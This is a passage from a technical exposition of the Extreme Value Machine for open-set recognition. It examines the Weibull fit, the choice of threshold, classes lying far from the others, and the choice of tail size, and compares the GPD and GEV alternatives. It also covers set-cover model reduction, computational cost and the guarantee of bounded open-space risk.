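Setting $\kappa=ra$ turns this into $r^2-r-1=0$, whose positive solution is the golden ratio, $r=(1+\sqrt5)/2\approx1.618$. The fitted shape is therefore about 62% too large, whatever the exponent. The scale equation then gives the whole curve:

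$$\Psi(t)=\exp\!\left[-2.618\left(\frac{t}{u}\right)^{1.618a}\right].$$

The fitted curve falls more steeply with distance than it should. When $a=6$, the fitted shape is 9.7, close to that of the worked example. Compared with a curve of the same scale and the correct shape of 6, the acceptance radius is 2% larger at $\delta=0.5$ and 7% smaller at $\delta=0.05$, so the mistake makes the EVM slightly more cautious at low thresholds.

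The mismatch has a larger effect on the claim's scope. For $a=6$ and $\tau=75$, the table compares the fitted curve with the share of kept margins that are larger than $t$ and with the probability that the smallest margin is larger than $t$, which is approximately $\exp[-\tau(t/u)^a]$.

| $t/u$ | Share of kept margins above $t$ | Fitted $\Psi$ | Probability that the smallest margin exceeds $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
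| 0.4 | 0.996 | 0.9996 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.74 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.39 | practically 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.07 | practically 0 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.001 | practically 0 |

The fitted curve describes the kept margins fairly well but the smallest margin very poorly. At $\delta=0.5$, the EVM's radius is 0.87 of the cutoff, while the median of the smallest margin is only 0.46 of it. This mismatch matters for the theorem, which is about minimal margins. It matters less for the informal motivation, in which any of the $\tau$ nearest points might have been the nearest in another draw of the data. Under that reading, the Weibull curve is a reasonable smooth summary of $\tau$ candidate margins, but extreme value theory does not guarantee the fit.

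At the cutoff, $\Psi$ is $e^{-2.618}\approx0.073$ for every exponent. With any lower threshold, a point accepts some inputs farther away than the largest margin in its fit. All the thresholds in the Letter test were below 0.073, so if those margins followed a power law, each point on its own would have accepted inputs beyond its 75th margin.

If the exponent is the same at every training point, using a curve with the wrong shape changes the number that the EVM outputs as a probability but not the decisions it can make. $\Psi$ then depends only on the ratio $t/u$, as would a curve with the correct shape. The two curves therefore rank all points in the same order and, with a suitable change of threshold, accept the same regions. The wrong shape affects the comparison between training points only when their exponents differ.

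### A threshold without an error rate

Vignotto and Engelke prefer to choose the threshold $\delta$ so that the EVM wrongly rejects a fixed share of known inputs, but Rudd and colleagues offer no way to do this. The fit ignores how widely a class's own members are spread, so a threshold of 0.05 does not mean that the EVM will reject 5% of known inputs.

This is more a gap in the original paper than a defect of the model, since a developer can add the missing step. For each training point, the developer finds the highest inclusion probability it gets from the other points of its class, then sets $\delta$ so that 5% of these values fall below it. The fits for a class use only points from other classes, so leaving out one point doesn't change the curves of the rest of its class. The EVM will then reject at most about 5% of the training points, because another class may accept some of those that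 fall below $\delta$ for their own class. Vignotto and Engelke set the thresholds of their own classifiers in nearly the same way, by treating each training point in turn as a new input.

Such a threshold does not determine the error rate on unknown inputs. In *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, including Boult, propose a test closer to real use. The developer must predict a threshold from known validation data and a surrogate set of unknown inputs, then apply it unchanged to the test data. The researchers introduced this test because many evaluations had tuned thresholds on the test set.

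### Classes far from all the others

Multiplying every distance in the worked example by ten puts the five nearest other-class points at distances from 20 to 28. The shape stays at 9.69, the scale rises to 12.6, and the acceptance radius at $\delta=0.5$ grows from 1.22 to 12.2. The known class has not changed. If its members all lie within distance 1 of each other and an unknown class appears at distance 5, the EVM gives the unknown class's members an inclusion probability of about 0.9999, even though no known example lies near them.

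Vignotto and Engelke argue that this gives an unjustified advantage to classes far from the others, because the distance between two known classes doesn't indicate how close an unknown class may be to either. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) repeats the objection and, like Vignotto and Engelke, ranks it above the one about the threshold.

The best defence of letting an isolated class extend far into a sparse region is that every method needs some assumption about how far a class extends, and the region contains no evidence against the nearest class. That makes the nearest class the obvious choice if the input belongs to a known class, but it is a weak reason for not labelling the input "unknown", because a classifier has the least information in sparse regions.

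The obvious adjustments don't help much. A smaller distance multiplier shrinks every radius by the same proportion, so the isolated class's radii stay just as large relative to the others, and the models for points in crowded areas may start to reject members of their own class. A smaller $\tau$ does not help if even the nearest other-class point is far away. Known unknowns would help if some lay near the isolated class, because they would count as other-class points in the fit.

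How often the problem arises depends on the data. The fitted scales clustered near 1 in both of Rudd and colleagues' datasets, with a slightly longer tail on Letter, which means few points can have had a reach many times larger than the rest. Cosine distance also limits the problem because it cannot exceed 2.

Vignotto and Engelke showed this failure in a simulation. They drew 600 training points from three two-dimensional Gaussian distributions, one for each known class. The 800 test points came from the same three classes and a fourth, unknown one, which was clearly separate from the rest but closer to one known class than the known classes were to each other. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random known input gets a better score than a random unknown one. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, so the lack of a rule for $\delta$ could not affect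 the result. With a tail size of 20, the EVM had an AUC of 0.853, while their two alternative classifiers reached 0.997 and 0.999. Other tail sizes gave similar results.

An AUC of 0.853 is poor for a problem that a person could solve by looking at the plot. The simulation uses a single arrangement chosen to expose the weakness, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is. It also shows that the isolated-class problem is separate from the objection about gaps. Gaussian distributions extend over the whole plane, so the true lower bound on the margins was zero, as the EVM assumes, and the EVM still failed.

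### Two classifiers that ignore distances between classes

Both alternatives treat all the known classes as one class and only decide whether an input is known. A separate classifier then has to label the inputs they accept.

The GPD classifier, named after the generalised Pareto distribution, looks at the distances from a new input to its $k$ nearest training points. If the input lies among the training data, these distances follow the power law, and some are much smaller than others. If it lies outside, they are all similar, because the gap to the data makes up most of each distance. The classifier measures this with

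$$\hat\xi=-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{D_{(k+1)}}{D_{(i)}},$$

where $D_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest distance. For inputs inside the data this approaches $-1/p$ as the training set grows, and for inputs outside it approaches 0. In the two-dimensional simulation, the known test points did give values near $-1/2$, and the unknown ones gave values much closer to 0. An input that passes this check faces another. The classifier estimates how large a ball around the input would have to be to contain a share $1/n$ of the training distribution, where $n$ is the number of training points, and it rejects the input if the ball is too large.

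The GEV classifier is simpler. It computes the distance from each training point to its nearest neighbour of any class and fits a generalised extreme value distribution to the negatives of these $n$ distances. It rejects an input whose nearest-neighbour distance would be unusually large under that distribution. Here the data really are minima, one per training point, but they come from places with different densities and are not quite independent, and Vignotto and Engelke call the approach heuristic. A single distribution may also fit some classes badly. In the preprint, they suggest training a separate classifier for each class if one class dominates the mixture.

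The GPD classifier won the rerun of the Letter test with $k=22$, but the differences between methods were much smaller than in the simulation. The GEV classifier was competitive with the EVM, and both beat Isolation Forest, a method that finds outliers with random decision trees. The scores are not comparable with those in the original Letter test, because Vignotto and Engelke computed precision and recall for rejected unknown letters, while the original F1 was for correctly labelled known ones. The threshold from the openness formula is a target rate of false rejections in the GPD and GEV classifiers but an inclusion probability in the EVM, so part of the GPD classifier's lead may come from a threshold that suits it better.

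Vignotto and Engelke's other real dataset was on thyroid disease, and the EVM could not be used on it. The GPD classifier had an AUC of 0.931, the one-class SVM 0.912, the GEV classifier 0.897 and Isolation Forest 0.760. None of these experiments used deep features, and Vignotto and Engelke left image datasets such as ImageNet for later work. Their results therefore do not show whether the alternatives beat the EVM on the kind of data people mostly use it for.

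### Choosing the tail size

Rudd and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the variation in performance to the tail size, the number of values kept for the fit, and they acknowledge that extreme value theory provides no principled way to choose it. The theory does require that, as the sample grows, the number of values kept also grows while their share of the sample shrinks towards zero. The choice for a real dataset is a compromise, because keeping few values makes the fit noisy and keeping many includes values too far from the extreme for the limiting distribution to apply.

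The tuned tail size of 75 on Letter looks like a tail, but the one used in the first stage of the ImageNet experiment does not. That stage had 50 classes and 4,096 deep features per image. An automated search ran 50 trials of threefold validation with tail sizes between 100 and 32,000. Each validation run trained on two-thirds of the data, so Rudd and colleagues multiplied the best value by 1.5, which gave 33,998. The training set had 64,817 points, so the fit for each point used more than half of the dataset.

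Rudd and colleagues call this surprising but defend it. They argue for dividing the tail size by the number of dimensions and the number of classes, because a boundary can lie in more directions when the space has more dimensions. They report 0.17 points per dimension per class on both datasets.

The ImageNet figure is right, since $33{,}998/(4{,}096\times50)=0.166$. The Letter figure is $75/(16\times26)=0.18$, slightly above the reported value, and it requires counting all 26 letters, although the open-set test trained on only 15. With 15 classes the result is 0.31, almost twice the ImageNet value. Even an exact match between two datasets would be weak evidence, because there are many ways to normalise two numbers and no theorem supports this one. Dividing by the number of features is also doubtful. As Engelke and colleagues explain, small distances depend on the intrinsic dimension, which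 can be well below the number of coordinates.

The power law offers a better defence, because with a high exponent even a very large tail increases the radius only slightly. The radius grows in proportion to $\tau^{1/a}$, so raising the tail from 1% to 50% of the other-class points multiplies it by $50^{1/a}$. That is 7.1 for an exponent of 2, but 1.28 for 16 and 1.04 for 100. This cannot be the full explanation, since a power law that holds near zero is unlikely to hold for half of all distances, and the tail size would not dominate the method's performance if it hardly changed the radius. It is more natural to conclude that with $\tau=33{,}998$ the Weibull distribution is a flexible curve fitted to the nearer half of the data, and that the search picked the radius that worked best.

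Earlier work in this line also used large tails. In their 2010 experiments, Scheirer and colleagues fitted Weibull distributions to between 5% and 50% of the available scores, and the best tail size grew with the size of the gallery.

### Tuning on held-out known classes

Theory does not determine $\tau$, so Rudd and colleagues chose it by cross-class validation, treating some known classes as if they were unknown. Vignotto and Engelke object that known classes carry no information about unknown ones, and they conclude that a good method should have as few settings as possible.

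The objection is too strong as a general statement. If the unknown classes come from the same source as the known ones, as with further letters of an alphabet, the hidden classes are a fair sample of the unknown ones. Both experiments by Rudd and colleagues satisfy this condition, because their known and unknown classes come from the same dataset. The condition may fail in deployment, where nobody chooses the unknown inputs. In the simulation with three Gaussian classes, for example, hiding one of the known classes would test rejection at the large distances between known classes, which is easy, and the settings that did well could still fail on the unknown class nearby.

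Vignotto and Engelke partly had the same problem. For the thyroid data, they tried five values of $k$ and reported the one with the best ROC curve, which they could identify only by using the sick patients in the test set. They found good performance over a wide range of $k$, so the choice probably mattered little, but even a method with one setting needs a way to choose its value.

Cruz and colleagues set thresholds using surrogate unknowns. These provide evidence from outside the known classes, but the result then depends on how closely they resemble the real unknowns. The test at least exposes that dependence, because the threshold cannot change once the real unknowns appear.

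Boult's group has since tried to eliminate such settings. In *GHOST* (2025), Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues report from experience that methods based on extreme value theory are resource-intensive to tune and sensitive to both their settings and mislabelled data. They add that large datasets such as ImageNet often lack suitable data splits for choosing settings fairly, and they cite *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) for the finding that the EVM and OpenMax did worse than some simple baselines. Their method, GHOST, records the mean and standard deviation of every deep feature for each class. For a new input, it adds up how many standard deviations each feature is from its mean for the predicted class, then divides the network's highest class score, taken before softmax, by that sum. It rejects the input if the result is too low. The developer still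 has to choose the rejection threshold, but not a tail size or distance function.

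## Set-cover reduction and the cost of a large model

The EVM as described so far stores every training point and its Weibull model. On Letter, with 15,000 training points of 16 numbers each, this takes very little storage or computation. With deep features from a large image collection, storage and speed become serious problems, so Rudd and colleagues added a step that discards redundant points.

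### The cost of keeping every point

The standard ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. Suppose each image has 4,096 deep features, as with AlexNet, and each feature takes four bytes.

Training begins by computing the distances between training points. For 1.28 million points, the full table of distances has 1.6 trillion entries and would fill about 6.6 terabytes. The EVM can be trained one class at a time, so the computer never has to hold the whole table at once. The table for one class of 1,280 images against all the others takes about 6.6 gigabytes, and the computer can discard each row after extracting its $\tau$ smallest values. Computing all the distances takes roughly $1.3\times10^{16}$ operations, which would take at least 22 minutes on a processor that performs ten trillion operations per second. That is practical, but the work grows with the square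 of the number of images, so ten times as many images would take a day and a half.

Training then fits one Weibull distribution per point. The cap on iterations keeps the time for each fit constant only if the tail size $\tau$ is fixed. Each iteration goes through all $\tau$ margins, so it takes about 450 times as much computation with the ImageNet value of 33,998 as with the Letter value of 75.

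After training, the EVM has to compare each new input with every stored point. The table compares this with a linear output layer, the usual last step of a neural network, which stores one vector per class. The 74,845 points are those left after reduction in Rudd and colleagues' experiment with 200 ImageNet classes.

| Model | Vectors stored | Memory | Multiplications per input |
|---|---|---|---|
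| EVM, every ImageNet training point, 1,000 classes | 1.28 million | 21 GB | 5.2 billion |
| Linear layer, 1,000 classes | 1,000 | 16 MB | 4.1 million |
| EVM after reduction, 200 classes | 74,845 | 1.2 GB | 307 million |
| Linear layer, 200 classes | 200 | 3.3 MB | 0.8 million |

The Weibull parameters add only two numbers per point, so almost all the memory goes to the feature vectors. Even the reduced EVM is about 370 times as large as the linear layer for the same classes.

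Reduction makes the stored model smaller and queries faster. It doesn't reduce the computation needed for initial training, because the algorithm uses the fitted models to identify redundant points.

### Reduction as a set-cover problem

If many points of one class lie close together compared with their distance from other classes, their models accept nearly the same inputs. Rudd and colleagues make this precise with a cover threshold $\varsigma$. A point $x_i$ covers a point $x_j$ of the same class if $\Psi_i(x_j)\ge\varsigma$, which means that $x_j$ lies within the acceptance radius of $x_i$ at that threshold. Every point covers itself, since $\Psi_i(x_i)=1$. Covering need not be mutual, because a point with a large radius can cover one whose radius is too small to include the first point.

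The goal is to keep as few points as possible while covering the whole class. For a class with $N_l$ points, let $I_i$ be 1 if the EVM keeps $x_i$ and 0 if not. The problem is then

$$\text{minimise}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N_l} I_i\quad\text{such that for every } j \text{ some } i \text{ has } I_i=1 \text{ and } \Psi_i(x_j)\ge\varsigma.$$

This is a case of set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets in a given collection that together contain every element. Each point contributes the set of points it covers. The kept points are the extreme vectors.

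Set cover is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every large instance exactly in a reasonable time. Rudd and colleagues use a greedy approximation, which works on one class at a time:

1. Compute all distances within the class and list the points that each point covers.
2. Keep the point that covers the most points not yet covered.
3. Mark those points as covered.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the kept points cover the entire class.

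The number of points kept is at most $1+\ln N_l$ times the minimum. A short argument shows why. Suppose that the best solution uses $m$ points. Those $m$ points cover everything, so at any stage at least one of them covers at least $1/m$ of what is still uncovered, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $t$ choices, the number of uncovered points is therefore at most

$$N_l\left(1-\frac1m\right)^{t}< N_l\,e^{-t/m}.$$

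Once $t$ reaches $m\ln N_l$, this is below 1, so no points are left. For a class of 1,300 images the factor is about 8.2. Rudd and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm has a better general guarantee. The guarantee is for the worst case over arbitrary sets, though, so it gives little indication of how close the greedy result comes to the minimum on real features.

The algorithm takes on the order of $N_l^2$ steps per class, because it compares every pair of points in the class. For ImageNet with 1,000 classes of equal size, that makes 1.6 billion pairs in total, a thousandth of the number in the full distance table. The reduction therefore takes much less computation here than the distances needed for the fits.

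### Six points on a line

Suppose a class has training points at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, each with the Weibull model from the earlier worked example. At $\varsigma=0.5$, each point then covers a radius of 1.22.

| Point | Covers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 3, 4 |
| 10 | 10 |

The points at 1, 2 and 3 tie for the first choice. If the algorithm takes the earliest, it keeps 1, then 3, then 10. This is the smallest number of points that covers everything, because only 10 covers 10 and no single point covers all of 0 to 4. If it takes 2 first instead, then 0, 4 and 10 are left. No remaining point covers more than one of them, so the greedy algorithm keeps four points, one more than the minimum.

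Rudd and colleagues argue that outliers seldom cover many other points, so they enter the model "very late, if at all". In the example, the point at 10 enters last, but it must enter because the algorithm cannot stop while a point is uncovered. An outlier is left out only if another point of the same class covers it or if the developer caps the number of points.

Rudd and colleagues' algorithm runs separately on each class, so it doesn't remove an outlier just because a point from another class covers it, which they say generally happens. A mislabelled point in the middle of another class has a small radius because its nearest other-class points are very close. It probably covers only itself, and the other points with its label are too far away to cover it. It therefore stays in the model, which still assigns a small region inside the other class to the wrong label.

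The algorithm can even select an outlier first. Suppose the points at 0 to 4 stay in place, the outlier moves from 10 to 20, and five other-class points lie between −22.0 and −22.8. After refitting, the point at 4 has a radius of about 13.2 and covers the points from 0 to 4. The outlier is further from the other class, so its radius is about 21.2 and it covers all six points. The algorithm keeps it and stops. The EVM now represents a class whose members mostly lie between 0 and 4 by a ball centred on 20. It rejects a new example at −2, which the full model would have accepted easily, and accepts an input at 40. Rudd and colleagues' claim depends on outliers lying near other classes. It can fail for outliers on the side of a class that faces away from the others, the same sparse regions where Vignotto and Engelke found that the EVM accepted inputs too readily.

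In *Exploring the Open World Using Incremental Extreme Value Machines*, Koch, Liebezeit and colleagues (2022) also found the reduction sensitive to outliers. They compared several reductions on a small artificial dataset with three classes, and set cover limited to a fixed number of points gave scattered decision boundaries. On photographs, they found that it was poor at picking the most important points when the members of a class were widely spread.

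### Which inputs the reduced model still accepts

If the rejection threshold $\delta$ is no higher than the cover threshold $\varsigma$, the reduced EVM doesn't reject any of its training points. Every training point $x_j$ has a kept point $x_i$ of the same class with $\Psi_i(x_j)\ge\varsigma$, so its score for that class is at least $\delta$. The EVM can still mislabel $x_j$ if another class gives it a higher score.

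This guarantee applies to the rule that takes the highest inclusion probability in each class. Averaging the $k$ largest values weakens it, because a training point may have only one kept point nearby. In the line example with $k=2$, the point at 0 has an average of 0.95 before the reduction. Afterwards, it gets 0.90 from the kept point at 1 and almost nothing from the others, so its average falls to 0.45 and the EVM rejects it at $\delta=0.5$.

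With averaging, a training point's score is only guaranteed to be at least $\varsigma/k$. Rudd and colleagues used $\varsigma=0.5$ in their main experiments. On Letter, $k=4$ gave a minimum of 0.125, above the highest rejection threshold of 0.072. On ImageNet, $k=6$ gave a minimum of 0.083. They chose the ImageNet threshold $\delta$ from values between 0.05 and 0.3, and only the lowest of these is below that minimum. The reduced ImageNet model could therefore have rejected some of the images it was trained on.

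A cap on the number of points removes the guarantee. With a cap of two, the algorithm keeps 1 and 3, and the point at 10 gets a score of almost zero. The developer would want this if the point at 10 is a labelling error, but not if it is the only example of an unusual variety of the class, because the EVM would then lose that variety. The algorithm has no information to distinguish the two cases.

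New examples have no such guarantee. Under the original decision rule, the accepted region is a union of balls, and discarding points removes balls without enlarging the others. In the line example at $\delta=0.5$, the full model accepts −1.22 to 5.22 around the main group, while the reduced model accepts only −0.22 to 4.22. A new example at −0.5 is half a unit from a training point and scores 0.9999 in the full model. In the reduced model, its nearest kept point is 1.5 away and it scores 0.005. Steep Weibull curves make such losses at the edge of a class abrupt. The smaller region may also exclude some unknown inputs, so overall open-set performance could improve or worsen.

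### How far the model shrinks

Rudd and colleagues used the Letter dataset, with all 26 letters as known classes, to measure the effect of compression. They varied the cover threshold to keep a given share of the training points, called the vector ratio.

| Cover threshold $\varsigma$ | Vector ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 96% |
| 0.492 | 0.5 | comparable to using all points |
| 0.186 | 0.4 | comparable to using all points |
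| 0.008 | 0.1 | 92% |

Discarding 60% of the points had almost no effect on the error rate. Discarding 90% doubled it from 4% to 8%, which may still be worthwhile on a small device. Rudd and colleagues conclude that a wide range of cover thresholds works well. The shape of the Weibull curve helps explain this. In the worked example, lowering $\varsigma$ from 0.492 to 0.008 increases the covered radius by only 22%, from 1.22 to 1.49.

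This was a closed-set test with no unknown letters, so it measured only whether the right class had the highest score. A score of 0.005 is enough for a correct answer if every other class scores lower, but it would lead to rejection in an open-set test. The model with a tenth of the points used a cover threshold of 0.008, well below the rejection thresholds of 0.037 to 0.072 that Rudd and colleagues used when five to eleven letters were unknown. At those thresholds, the model could have rejected part of its own training set. The result supports heavy compression for classification, but it is not evidence about how compression affects the rejection of unknowns.

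In the open-set experiment on Letter, with $\varsigma=0.5$, the EVM kept fewer than half of the training points. Its vector ratio was about a tenth that of the SVM-based methods, which stored more vectors than there were training points. This can happen because a multiclass SVM classifier trains a separate SVM for each class, and the same training point can be a support vector in several of them. Storing each shared vector once avoids some of this duplication. Rudd and colleagues point out that this saves less computation for the W-SVM, because its SVMs use different kernels and so need separate calculations even for a shared vector.

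The ImageNet experiment started with 50 classes and added 50 more at a time, again with $\varsigma=0.5$. The last column below is calculated from the others by subtraction, assuming that the reduction ran only on the newly added classes, as Rudd and colleagues' description implies.

| Classes | Training points so far | Points kept | Vector ratio | Share of newest batch kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
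| 50 | 64,817 | 16,309 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 100 | 129,395 | 35,213 | 0.27 | 29% |
| 150 | 194,217 | 52,489 | 0.27 | 27% |
| 200 | 255,224 | 74,845 | 0.29 | 37% |

Reducing the model to about a quarter of the training points is useful, but the number of stored points still grows roughly in proportion to the training data, and slightly faster here. If 29% of the points were kept, all 1,000 ImageNet classes would need about 375,000 vectors, or 6 gigabytes.

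A plausible cause of the increase in the last column is that the tail size stayed at 33,998 while the pool of other-class points grew. The tail became a smaller share of the pool and ended at nearer points, which shortens the margins, so each point covers less of its class. Rudd and colleagues likewise note that a larger tail gives more coverage, so the same cover threshold keeps fewer points.

The distance multiplier has a similar effect. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) replaces the factor 0.5 with 0.45 to leave some room for unknown classes between known ones. In the line example, this shrinks the covered radius from 1.22 to 1.10, and the reduction still works. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* selected 0.2 for several of its models. At that value the radius would be 0.49, so no point would cover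 its neighbour and all six would remain. Tuning the EVM for tighter rejection can therefore remove most of the compression.

### Fixing the number of points in advance

A developer with limited memory usually wants to set the model's size, which depends on the cover threshold in a way that is hard to predict. Rudd and colleagues handle this with bisection. The developer specifies a budget for each class and a tolerance. The search begins with the range from 0 to 1 for $\varsigma$ and repeats the following steps:

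1. Set $\varsigma$ to the middle of the range and run the greedy algorithm.
2. If it keeps too many points, continue with the lower half of the range, where each point covers more.
3. If it keeps too few, continue with the upper half.
4. Stop when the number matches the budget or when $\varsigma$ changes by less than the tolerance. If there are still too many points, keep those that the greedy algorithm chose first.

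With a tolerance of 0.001, the search takes about ten runs of the greedy algorithm. In the line example with a budget of three, the first trial at $\varsigma=0.5$ keeps three points, and the outlier at 10 takes up a third of the budget. With a budget of two, the search lowers $\varsigma$ until it reaches the tolerance but still finds three points, so the final cut removes the outlier. Whether an outlier is kept therefore depends on the budget, not on a test for outliers.

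Another approach is to shrink the data before fitting. James Henrydoss, Boult and others developed the clustering-based C-EVM (2020) to do this. According to Koch and colleagues, the C-EVM first clusters each class with DBSCAN, which joins points in dense regions and does not need the number of clusters in advance. It then fits Weibull models to the cluster centres instead of the original points.

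In principle, clustering the points before fitting saves more than set cover does, because it reduces the number of distances and fits as well as the size of the stored model. If clustering halves the number of points, the distance table shrinks to a quarter of its size. But the centres also replace the other-class points in each fit, so a fixed tail size covers a larger share of the data and has to be tuned again. The developer also can't set the final model size directly. In Koch and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, DBSCAN removed only about 3% of the points on average. It left 2,294 points for 50 known classes, and the resulting classifier behaved almost exactly like the ordinary EVM, probably because there were too few training images per class for DBSCAN to merge many of them.

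Koch and colleagues instead propose a weighted K-set cover, which keeps $K$ points per class and has no cover threshold. Each point starts with a score equal to the sum of the inclusion probabilities that it gives to the points of its class:

$$s_i=\sum_j\Psi_i(x_j).$$

The algorithm keeps the point with the highest score, $x_a$, and subtracts $\Psi_i(x_a)$ from the score of every remaining point $x_i$. It repeats this until it has $K$ points. The subtraction is meant to discourage choosing two points that cover each other. The algorithm takes on the order of $N^2$ steps for a class of $N$ points, while bisection takes that many for each trial. In Koch and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm took about a quarter as long as bisection.

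This method treats outliers very differently. In the line example, the point at 10 gives practically nothing to any other point, so the method ranks it last and leaves it out when the budget is three. Koch and colleagues consider the concentration on dense centres an advantage because it leaves more of the space open for unknown classes.

The weighted version can keep many redundant points from one part of a class and none from another, because its formula removes credit only for the kept point itself. The other points that it covers still count in the remaining scores, whereas ordinary set cover gives no further credit for a point that is already covered. Suppose that a class consists of two separate groups, one with 100 points and one with 50, and that inclusion probabilities are close to 1 within a group and close to 0 between groups. Points in the large group start with scores of about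 100, and each choice lowers the scores of the rest by about 1, so the algorithm would make about 50 choices there before it took anything from the small group. With Koch and colleagues' budget of ten, the EVM would store ten nearly interchangeable points and reject the whole smaller group. Ordinary set cover would keep one point from each group and stop. The weighted version is therefore safer when stray points are mostly errors, but riskier when a class has several distinct forms.

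Both budgeted methods reduce query time, as expected. On CIFAR-100, the models with 10 points per class took 2.4 seconds to classify the 10,000 test images, and the larger models took 14.7 seconds.

### Speeding up the training

Methods that reduce the model after fitting don't reduce the computation needed for the first round of training. The simplest way to speed up that round is to use parallel hardware, because the fits are independent and the distances between many pairs of vectors can be computed as a large matrix multiplication. Boult's laboratory publishes VAST, a package that runs the EVM on graphics processors (GPUs). *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* used VAST to compute the distances and did not reduce the model. The package also includes a GPU version of the Weibull-fitting library. According to its description on Ecosyste.ms, this version is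 considerably faster than the original, but its fitted parameters can differ slightly.

The older Python package on PyPI runs on several processor threads and accepts precomputed distances. This helps with tuning because the same distances can be reused for every tail size. Changing the distance multiplier only rescales $\lambda$, so it doesn't require a new fit. A search over ten tail sizes and eight multipliers, like the one in *Large-Scale Evaluation*, could therefore use ten rounds of fitting instead of 80.

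This package doesn't reduce the model unless the user sets a cover threshold, and *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* also retained every point. Published results for "the EVM" therefore often describe the full model, with no reduction in computation at query time.

Rudd and colleagues also consider a faster search for the nearest other-class points. Sorting all $N$ distances for one point takes on the order of $N\log N$ steps. A k-d tree, which repeatedly splits the data along one coordinate, can reduce this to about $\tau\log N$ by skipping branches that are too far away. Skipping a branch safely requires a true metric, in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Cosine distance violates this condition. For vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, the distance from the first to the last is 1, but the two steps through the middle vector total only 0.59. Rudd and colleagues conclude that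 such trees may be incompatible with cosine distance, the distance that worked on deep features.

There is a way around this particular obstacle. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, then

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2\,u\cdot v=2\,d_C(u,v),$$

so the nearest points in Euclidean distance are also the nearest in cosine distance. A tree built on the scaled vectors finds the right neighbours, and halving the squared distances gives the cosine values for the fit. Two other obstacles are more serious. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a k-d tree can rarely rule out a branch and ends up examining most of the data. And a tree helps only if the tail is small. With $\tau=33{,}998$ and 64,817 training points, even the ideal count of $\tau\log N$ is about half of $N\log N$.

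Rudd and colleagues support their claim of efficiency by comparing the EVM with a kernel density classifier by Haines and Xiang, which can also learn new classes. That classifier estimates how densely each class fills the space around an input. After 24 hours on the ImageNet experiment, it had processed fewer than 40 of the 255,224 training images. At that rate, training would have taken about 18 years, so they left the classifier out of their results. The EVM and NNO each finished within hours.

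The projection assumes a constant rate, and Rudd and colleagues limit their conclusion to the method as implemented. The projection shows that this program was unusable at that scale, so improving on it is a low standard for the EVM. NNO is a more demanding comparison because it stores one mean per class and is about as small as a linear layer. Rudd and colleagues acknowledge that computing class means is noticeably more efficient than fitting Weibull distributions, so the EVM's extra computation is justified only if it improves recognition.

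## What bounded open-space risk guarantees

NNO takes much less computation than the EVM, but both come with the same theoretical claim, that they limit open-space risk. Rudd and colleagues write that the extreme vectors provide "an abating bound on open space risk", but they don't prove a theorem about it or report the risk for either of their datasets. The support for the claim comes from two earlier papers that Boult co-authored.

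### Compact abating probability

*Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, which introduced the W-SVM, also introduced the compact abating probability (CAP) model. In a CAP model, the probability of class membership falls, or abates, as an input moves from known data towards open space. Applying a threshold to this probability leaves a compact region, meaning one that is closed and does not stretch to infinity.

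Bendale and Boult generalised the idea to sums of finitely many CAP models with non-negative weights. Their theorem is that for any target level of open-space risk, including zero, there is a threshold on the sum that achieves it. In the proof, each model on its own has a threshold at which it accepts a compact region with zero risk, and a finite union of compact regions is compact. They note that the same argument covers the maximum of the models, which the EVM uses.

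Bendale and Boult also warn that their theorems are "not a license to claim" that every classifier with a rejection threshold manages open-space risk. The scores have to fall with distance from known samples, and softmax probabilities do not always do so. They add that a classifier may generalise little or not at all at the threshold where its open-space risk is zero.

### Why the accepted volume stays finite

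Open-space risk is the accepted volume in open space divided by the total accepted volume. "Bounded risk" has to mean that the accepted volume stays finite as the surrounding ball $S_o$ grows, because the ratio itself is at most 1 for every classifier.

This is easy to show for the EVM. Suppose it stores $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, uses Euclidean distance and has a threshold $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Its accepted region is then the union of balls set by the acceptance radii $r_i(\delta)$:

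$$A_\delta=\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}B\bigl(x_i,r_i(\delta)\bigr),$$

where $B(x,r)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. Balls can overlap, so the volume of the union is at most the sum of their volumes:

$$\operatorname{vol}(A_\delta)\le V_d\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i^{\,d}\left(\ln\frac1\delta\right)^{d/\kappa_i},\qquad V_d=\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}.$$

Here $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. There are finitely many terms, and each is finite. Once $S_o$ contains all the balls, enlarging it changes neither the numerator nor the denominator of the risk, so the ratio stays constant. It is below 1 because the space immediately around each stored point does not count as open.

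The table compares this with other classifiers in two or more dimensions, as the radius $r_o$ of the outer ball grows.

| Classifier | Accepted volume | Share of the outer ball | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM (half-space) | grows like $r_o^{\,d}$ | tends to ½ | tends to 1 |
| 1-vs-Set machine (slab) | grows like $r_o^{\,d-1}$ | tends to 0 | tends to 1 |
| Gaussian-kernel SVM with a positive constant | grows like $r_o^{\,d}$ | tends to 1 | tends to 1 |
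| EVM with Euclidean distance | stops growing | tends to 0 | stops below 1 |

The result still holds when the $k$ largest inclusion probabilities are averaged. If their average is at least $\delta$, the largest of them is too, so the input lies in the same union of balls. The result also holds after the set-cover reduction, which only removes balls from that union.

The threshold must be positive because a Weibull curve approaches zero with distance but never reaches it. NNO's score does reach zero, at a fixed distance from the class mean.

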